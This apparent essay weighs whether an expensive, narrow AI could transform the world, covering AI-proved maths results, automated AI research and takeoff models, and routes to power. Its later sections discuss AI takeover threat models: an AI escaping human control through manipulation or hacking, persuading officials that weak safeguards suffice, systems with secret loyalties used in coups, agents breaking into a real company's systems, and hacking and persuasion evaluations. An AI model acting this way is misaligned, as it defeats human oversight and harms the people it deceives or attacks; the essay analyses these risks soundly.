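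The Navier–Stokes proof has held up so far, though in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match its written paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, so the mismatch is probably not fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" but promised an unhurried review. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted.

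On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied several key steps. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers. Alpöge admits he doesn't yet fully understand parts of the proof. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* says that the Navier–Stokes result has not yet been verified as confidently.

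OpenAI also claims to have solved half of a third Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November. However, OpenAI had convened their committee, and they do not claim to fully understand the written version.

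| Result | Confirmation by December 2026 | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | A Lean check, and cautious acceptance by the Clay institute | The mismatch between paper and code, and the prize review |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force, claimed by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | No full outside check found | Data needed to check a key step |
| Riemann hypothesis | Certification by the Lean and Mathlib organisations | Human understanding of the whole proof, and the prize decision |
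| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Acceptance by the committee OpenAI convened | Publication of the written proof, and the other half of the problem |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for many of them | Possible errors in the others, as OpenAI acknowledges |

Even if every result holds, the direct economic effect may be small. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model weather or climate, because they already understand how well their methods work. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, said the new proof was unlikely to change how physicists work. Many mathematicians had already published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof mostly confirms what they were already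 assuming.

One possible exception is OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast an algorithm can solve certain problems. If the disproof is correct, it reopens questions about how fast computers could do tasks in areas from biology to databases. But an algorithm that beats a theoretical limit can still be far too slow to use.

The mathematical results matter more as evidence of ability. A system that solves a 90-year-old problem in four days might do something similarly impressive in engineering. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, cited in eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, argues that mathematics offers definite right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, while cancer research offers neither. The results therefore show that AI can be very good at finding and verifying discoveries when a computer can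 check the answer, but a computer could not have checked most inventions of the industrial revolution.

### Disputed credit

Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned whether OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes had benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge kept in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, and says an internal investigation found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. But the company acknowledges that it began its effort after hearing a rumour that it later connected to the pair. Merely knowing that a famous problem may be within reach helps a laboratory decide where to spend its money. A computing bill leaves out any human work that provided that knowledge, so it can understate the cost of a machine's discovery.

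### The objection from slow diffusion

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang argue in The Gradient that a technology matters only as far as institutions allow people to adopt it. In 1954 people hoped that nuclear power would make electricity almost free, but its share of the world's energy has stagnated since the 1990s. London still employs Underground drivers, at close to twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades. Ramani and Wang also point out that much practical knowledge is hard to write down. Someone who has never cooked won't make a great dish even with a very detailed recipe, and a firm that has never built a reactor might do no better with a brilliant design.

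Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades because people and organisations change slowly. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners rearranged their buildings and working methods to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI will be unimportant.

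This objection is much stronger against a sudden transformation than against a gradual one. Karnofsky's definition sets no deadline, and steam took about a century to reach its peak contribution. If the example system's discoveries were important enough, slow adoption would delay the transition without preventing it. It is therefore more plausible that such a system would be enough by itself over fifty years than over five. But a delay also gives cheap, broad AI more time to arrive, and if it did, it would be hard to tell which system had caused the transition.

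Urgency can also speed up the later stages. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, and health services gave billions of doses in the following year. But researchers had already spent decades on the underlying science, and governments paid for manufacturing before they knew which vaccines would work, which they would do for few other discoveries.

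Some discoveries need only a few people to adopt them. If the example system found a much cheaper way to make ammonia, the owners of a few hundred factories could put it to use, and billions of people might benefit without changing anything they do. But a better way to run hospitals would require millions of doctors, nurses and managers to change how they work, and a machine that excels only at theory, design and programming could do little to speed that up.

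## Judging whether automating AI research could be enough

AI research is the main case for the route claim, that a costly narrow system would soon lead to the cheap, broad AI that transforms the world. One reason is that an AI laboratory can use a discovery about AI in its next model without waiting for patient trials, construction or approval from most regulators. AI research also makes up a tiny share of all jobs, so a machine could do all of it and still be useless in most of the economy. AI researchers are expensive, so the machine could be expensive too. They produce better and cheaper AI, which can help with the next round of research. The work also suits the example system, since it consists largely of theory, design and programming.

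### From automated research to broad AI

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky defined PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) as one or more AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The definition doesn't limit what the AI can cost or require it to do ordinary jobs. But it includes laboratory work, which the example system can't do, and it doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be. A collection of systems that made science a tenth faster would arguably fit the definition, though hardly anyone would expect it to cause a new industrial revolution.

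In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of people's work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. In his model, abilities grow gradually as developers use more computing and better software to train AI. Once AI can do part of the research on chips and software, both improve faster, which shortens the time needed to reach AI that can do all of people's work. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers enter their own assumptions.

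As a simplified example, suppose AI that can do all work needs 10,000 times as much effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency) as AI that can do a fifth of it. If training runs use 4.5 times as much computing each year and software becomes three times as efficient, effective computing grows 13.5-fold a year and the gap takes 3.5 years to close. If AI then doubles the pace of software progress, so that efficiency rises ninefold a year, the gap closes in 2.5 years. This saves only a year because more than half of the original growth came from buying more computing, which faster software research doesn't directly speed up.

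Davidson's three-year figure may not apply to the route from the example system. He started counting when AI could do a fifth of all work, and a system that excels at AI research but can't do most other jobs might appear well before then.

### The feedback condition

A machine able to design better machines might not lead to an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on how quickly the difficulty grows, so the mathematician I. J. Good was too confident when he wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion.

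Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research using a fixed set of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long.

If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, and the laboratory has twice as much available. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next takes 8.5 months and the one after that takes 6, so progress speeds up without any new hardware. If r is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much research, so it takes 24 months, and the one after that takes 48. Progress slows down in this second case, even though AI does all the research in both.

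| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for a 200-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 7.6 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 199 years |

A 200-fold improvement would bring the example system from $5,000 an hour to $25, if its running cost fell in line with software efficiency. The last row shows how little software research could do alone if r were that low. It isn't a forecast, because laboratories would buy new chips during those 199 years.

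Even with a high r, progress can't speed up for ever, because every task takes some computing. So in a 2025 paper, Davidson and Houlden modelled how far software is from its limits as well as r. They also allowed for the jump in speed when a laboratory first deploys automated researchers, and for diminishing returns when many work at once. A thousand copies working for a day may achieve much less than one copy working for a thousand days, because the single copy can build on its earlier results.

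### Estimates of the return to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from evidence on past improvements in algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Whether it would is uncertain, because the evidence is consistent with values of r both above and below 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main estimates of how fast AI software improves. One study found that software efficiency triples each year. Laboratories' staff and their computing for experiments have also grown about threefold a year, which makes r almost exactly 1. Another estimate puts software progress at tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues find only 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones, which would make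 r about 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. These estimates aren't all comparable, because the tenfold figure covers the whole process of making a model, while the lower ones cover only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough research note, describes two possible feedback loops besides better software, in which AI improves chip design and helps produce more chips. The example system could contribute to chip design, but producing more chips means building factories, so the production loop would depend on people or other machines.

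### Whether computing for experiments is the limit

Erdil and Barnett raise the serious objection that AI research needs experiments as well as clever researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, a million brilliant researchers sharing today's chips would spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas.

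Nobody knows how much better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing, but their results were inconclusive. Laboratories could find out more by randomly assigning extra staff to some teams and extra chips to others, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

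Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also lets each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Training a new model from scratch takes months, but they argue that better methods may shorten training too. This argument is weaker if researchers have to test new methods on ever larger models. Gundlach found that algorithms have improved faster at large scale, which suggests that researchers may have to do so.

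Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals the computing power used for training, multiplied by either that computing power or software quality, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, ability is 10,000. Doubling software quality alone adds nothing, while doubling both raises ability to 40,000. An automated laboratory would then have to wait for more chips, however good its ideas were. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less discouraging explanation, which is that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, they might have found different methods.

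More revenue can also loosen the limit. If better AI brings in more customers, the laboratory can buy more chips, even before AI has much effect on the wider economy. But this takes longer than changing software, and local opposition can block the data centres that would house the chips. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

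### A laboratory of 400 people

In 2023, Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the contest entry that put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 per cent, considered two scenarios for a laboratory of 400 people. In one, AI automates half of the laboratory's work. In the other, the laboratory can employ AI workers at the same cost as human workers. We can estimate how much each might add using a few simple assumptions.

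Suppose every project needs both halves of the work in fixed proportions. If AI does one half for almost nothing, the 400 people can all work on the other half and complete as many projects as 800 could before. With r at 1, software would eventually become twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been, which is a lead of about eight months when efficiency triples every year. If AI never takes over more than half of the work, the lead stops growing.

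Now suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year, whether human or AI. The laboratory's 400 human researchers would cost $400 million a year, and 4,000 AI researchers would cost another $4 billion. A laboratory that spends $40 billion a year on computing, roughly Anthropic's rate in 2026, could afford that. With 11 times as many researchers and r still at 1, it would eventually gain a lead of about 2.2 years. But each researcher would have only an eleventh as much computing for experiments, so the lead would probably be smaller.

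Neither scenario includes feedback. If better software halves the cost of an AI worker, the same $4 billion buys 8,000 workers, who can then improve the software further. Whether this loop keeps accelerating progress depends on r and on the supply of computing, so AI workers who cost as much as people can be enough to start it but may not sustain it.

### What a superhuman researcher is worth

A laboratory can rationally pay far more than $25 an hour for research, because a small improvement applies to all of its computing. Suppose it spends $40 billion a year on computing and an improvement lasts for one year before competitors catch up or something better replaces it. If one copy of a system takes 2,000 hours to find the improvement, the most the laboratory should pay is:

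| Saving in computing | Value over one year | Most worth paying per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400 million | $200,000 |
| 0.1% | $40 million | $20,000 |
| 0.025% | $10 million | $5,000 |
| 0.01% | $4 million | $2,000 |

The example system would therefore pay for itself if a year of its work saved one part in 4,000 of the laboratory's computing. That doesn't justify buying unlimited copies, because a thousand would cost $10 billion a year and would together have to save a quarter of the computing, and many of them might find the same improvements.

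The laboratory also shouldn't pay $200,000 an hour for something its own staff would soon find. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much people spend to find improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, the contest's 33-fold gain would have cost less than $1 million. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and improvements to the largest models surely cost much more to find and test. But the estimate shows that the example system would be worth its price mainly for ideas that people would miss or find much later.

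Scarce computing can also make a good researcher more valuable. If the laboratory spends half of its $40 billion on experiments, and 400 researchers each spend 2,000 hours a year directing them, each researcher directs $25,000 worth of computing an hour. A machine that got a fifth more out of the same experiments would be worth an extra $5,000 an hour. So even if Erdil and Barnett are right that computing limits progress, a laboratory might still have good reason to buy the example system.

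### The case that broad automation matters more

Their article for Epoch AI disputes the expectation among leaders of AI companies that AI will change the economy mainly through research. They note that three of the five benefits Amodei hopes for in *Machines of Loving Grace* come from research in biology, neuroscience and economics. They estimate that research has accounted for only about a fifth of growth in labour productivity, or about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9 per cent annual growth. Even if AI made this contribution five times as large, productivity growth would rise only to about 3.4 per cent a year.

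One reply is that economic statistics leave out much of what people want from research. A cure for cancer might be worth far more to patients than it adds to output. Erdil and Barnett could accept this and still be right about their subject, economic growth.

Their estimate of value is less relevant to the route claim. If automated AI research led to a cheap AI that did most people's jobs, nearly all of the measured value would come from those jobs, even though the research had made it possible. The laboratory's 400 salaries would be a trivial part of the economy whether or not its research led to such an AI, so wages are a poor guide to the importance of an early step.

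Their argument about timing, that broad automation would come first, is a more serious objection. They say research jobs need abilities such as agency, working with images and other media, and staying coherent over long projects. If an AI with all of these could already do most other jobs, the example system would be little more than a thought experiment. But unlike the medical scientist in their illustration, an AI researcher mostly works on a computer. A laboratory can also speed up its work without automating any researcher's whole job. The timing argument is therefore fairly good evidence against a long period of fully automated research in an otherwise ordinary economy, but weaker evidence against partial automation that makes broad AI arrive sooner.

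### Faster research that doesn't produce broader AI

Automating AI research could also fall short if it improves AI only at the tasks AI already does well. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise output across the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to continue. A laboratory's models could therefore keep getting better at programming and mathematics while remaining poor at jobs where success is hard to measure or training data are scarce.

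Even the narrow acceleration might be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's computing to zero, the total halves and can fall no further. Some improvements also have an obvious limit. If a program uses 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. The authors call such temporary accelerations growth spurts.

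*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot can pick the low apples, but if it can't climb, people still have to pick the high ones. A laboratory that gets many quick gains from its agents one month therefore shouldn't assume it will get as many the next.

A system used only to raise benchmark scores could plausibly still discover how to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would quickly make AI broader. But a high r doesn't guarantee that particular discovery. The route to broad AI needs some way for narrow progress to lead to broad progress, as well as feedback strong enough to get there soon.

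### Measurements from inside the laboratories

By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share. That share doesn't measure how much faster research became, since Claude may have led easier parts or parts that weren't slowing the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of Claude's code had become the new constraint.

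Other tests come closer to measuring research ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper from the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than choosing what to study. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for its 2025 models. In METR's speedrun study, six models could each spend up to $10,000 improving an already highly optimised version of the training program, but they made only small contributions.

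The most informative measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on staff interviews and internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which implies that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions.

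The estimate calls for caution because it relies on well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower, as Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computing as the cause of the acceleration, but a new method can produce a speedup that looks like feedback from automated AI research. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration seemed to come from the arrival of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as others. Reasoning models had already arrived during METR's comparison period, though, so they can explain only part of the later change.

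Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said publishing it would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for predicting what happens next. In thezvi's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Without the bottleneck analysis, readers have little basis for judging whether that extrapolation is reasonable.

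Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress, and its August risk report did not conclude that its models had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July already had. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors the next day that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

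If broad AI were ten years away at the current pace of research, doubling that pace and holding it there would make it five. That would be a large change, but not a self-sustaining acceleration, which requires each improvement to speed up the next one enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate this in September 2026, before METR published its assessment. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They estimated that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those seven points also make research roughly three times as productive, a gain of about 15 per cent for each point.

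They estimated the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and 9 per cent a point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. They therefore judged that the loop was getting stronger but was not yet self-sustaining.

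Both the fourfold gain and the 15 per cent requirement could be wrong. The gain is probably too high, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them and research needs more than labour. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed questions. If the true gain were twofold, it would come to about 4 per cent a point. But the requirement depends on r. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year and r is therefore about 2.1, the requirement drops to 7 per cent, and the reported fourfold gain would exceed it. In October some Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but those estimates are even harder to interpret.

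In a separate note, two of the paper's authors call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). AI had probably sped up AI research considerably by late 2026, but the evidence that the process could continue without more people or chips was still weak.

This evidence also comes from a different kind of system than the $5,000-an-hour specialist in the example. Anthropic's researchers achieved their speed-up with fairly general assistants that they could use all day. Their experience makes it more plausible that a superhuman AI researcher would shorten the wait for cheap, broad AI. But it suggests that AI may already be fairly cheap and broad by the time such a researcher exists, in which case the stage of costly, narrow AI would be short or might never happen.

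## Judging whether hacking, weapons or persuasion could be enough

An AI could also transform the world by changing who holds power, without making anyone richer. This is the idea behind Karnofsky's third route, in which surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI drives the transition. A government, a company or a few people inside either might control the AI, or it might act for itself. Even if the system stayed expensive and most people kept their jobs, whoever had the decisive ability might determine what happened to everyone else.

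### Cognitive superpowers

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that might be particularly important to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives them as:

- intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent
- strategising, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
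- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to steal money and computers, or to escape
- technology research, to create weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, to earn money that pays for the rest

Bostrom called these abilities "superpowers" and argued that an AI could use some of them to gain others. For example, an AI that excelled at AI research might give itself the social skills it lacked. An AI skilled at hacking could steal money and hire people to do what it couldn't. If he is right, a system's present weaknesses are a poor guide to what it could do a year later.

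Some exchanges are easier than others, though. Stolen money can buy computing or programmers, but it can't easily buy an army's loyalty. An AI that improves itself through research also faces the same shortage of computing for experiments as any laboratory.

Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. One copy of the example system would outperform any single researcher but not all the world's researchers together, so his argument doesn't directly apply to it. He did think that an actor with only a few narrow strengths could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. But he was imagining a patient, well-coordinated actor with no opponents, and the hardest step would be getting rid of those opponents.

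The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Elephants, for example, have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

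### Power before growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that economic growth is a poor guide to when AI becomes decisive. He was more concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thought this could easily come years before growth speeds up.

He starts from the fact that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to become cheaper than the people whose jobs it does, and firms have to design products, test them and build factories. But taking over a political faction might require only one very intelligent AI that costs $1 million a day to run. In another of his scenarios, an AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, twice as much as the example system. It is worse than people at handling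 objects but better at science and at predicting what people will do. It is too expensive to change the economy much, yet clever enough to neutralise its opponents, perhaps just by persuading officials that inadequate safeguards are good enough.

Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until about 1850. A commenter objected that growth was already rising by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, but thought most of his points still held.

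The precedent is good evidence that power can shift before growth accelerates, but much weaker evidence that a single ability can cause the shift. The Europeans had ships, guns, settlers and local allies, and their diseases killed a large share of the people they conquered. Kokotajlo himself warned against relying heavily on the analogy, and accepted that the point of no return might coincide with faster growth or come years after it.

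### Coups that need fewer people

Anyone who attempts a coup usually needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company might build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts. Or a few people might keep superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion for themselves, and use them to gain enough power to stage a coup.

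Only exclusive access to such abilities clearly fits a narrow system. Replacing an army and a civil service would take AI that can do many different jobs, probably with robots. So although the paper is about power rather than growth, much of its argument depends on broad AI.

### Why price matters less

People who want power don't have to compare an AI's cost with wages. Kokotajlo's $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 0.05 per cent of what the United States spends on defence. A government that feared a rival would get the system first could pay many times that. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, although no business could have profited from them.

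Power can also depend on a small number of successes. One copy of a system might find the flaw that opens an enemy's command network, whereas doing a million people's jobs would take a million copies. Some people therefore treat cost as irrelevant for a single catastrophic act. But the cost of each attempt still matters to an attacker who needs to affect millions of people separately.

### Breaking into networks

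Hacking suits the example system better than most routes to power, because an attacker can do nearly all the work by programming. The clearest test results come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network for AI models to attack. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

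Mythos Preview failed a different simulation, which focused on systems that control industrial equipment. About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network simulation in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

These are impressive results against easy targets. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Suppose each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent. An attacker who can try ten times without penalty will succeed at least once 97 per cent of the time. If the defenders notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 30 per cent. A plot that requires control of ten such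 networks, with one attempt at each, has only a 0.6 per cent chance of success even if each attempt has a 60 per cent chance. AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

OpenAI has since reported success against harder targets. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, Astra found a way to run commands on a computer whose user had only opened a file in a well-protected browser. In another, it turned an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control.

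This answers part of the objection that AI can attack only badly protected systems. But OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and finding a way into a browser doesn't show that an AI can get past an alert security team. During an earlier test that didn't involve Astra, OpenAI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That is a better sign that these abilities work outside simulations.

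OpenAI released Astra to the public in September but restricted access to its advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, the model itself refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests. OpenAI also uses separate systems to detect and stop misuse. Such restrictions make attacks by customers harder, but the company, and anyone who can influence it, still has an ability that most people lack.

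### Changing people's minds

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a written conversation with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Most conversations lasted about 15 minutes. The table shows the average shift in agreement compared with people who chatted about something unrelated.

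| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals themselves. Among people who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group.

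The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. Five to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might keep opinions from drifting back, but the researchers didn't test this. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and giving up part of £1 is much easier than changing one's vote or disobeying an order.

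The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It normally wrote almost 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to about the speed and message length of a human debater, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This is evidence that AI can persuade people cheaply on a large scale, but not that an expensive system could persuade anyone of anything.

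Price therefore matters more for persuasion than for hacking. If the AI cost $5,000 per hour of conversation, a 14-minute conversation would cost about $1,170, and talking to ten million voters nearly $12 billion. At that price, trying to persuade a president, a general or the people who supervise the AI would make more sense. But an average effect on paid volunteers gives little reason to expect the same effect on someone with expert advisers and good reasons to be suspicious.

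None of these results shows that an AI could give anyone lasting power. AISI's simulations stop when the model controls the network, so they don't test whether an attacker would keep control after the owners disconnected the network and restored their backups. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and small gifts, which reveal little about whether people would obey a new government.

### Rivals and defenders

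Defenders can use AI too. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws. If a software company finds a flaw before attackers do and its customers install the fix, attackers can't use that flaw to get in. But many organisations install fixes slowly, and an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't installed them. Defensive AI also doesn't help much if the people planning a coup decide who gets access to it.

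An exclusive ability may not stay exclusive for long either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) includes among the sceptics' points that GPT-5.5 scored similarly to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Both models came out in April. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run, trailed the leading models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best of them, GLM-5.2, cost an estimated $46 for a full-length attempt at a simulated attack, compared with about $85 for the earlier Claude models it roughly matched.

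AISI cautioned that these results apply only to hacking and don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps of April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes later found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

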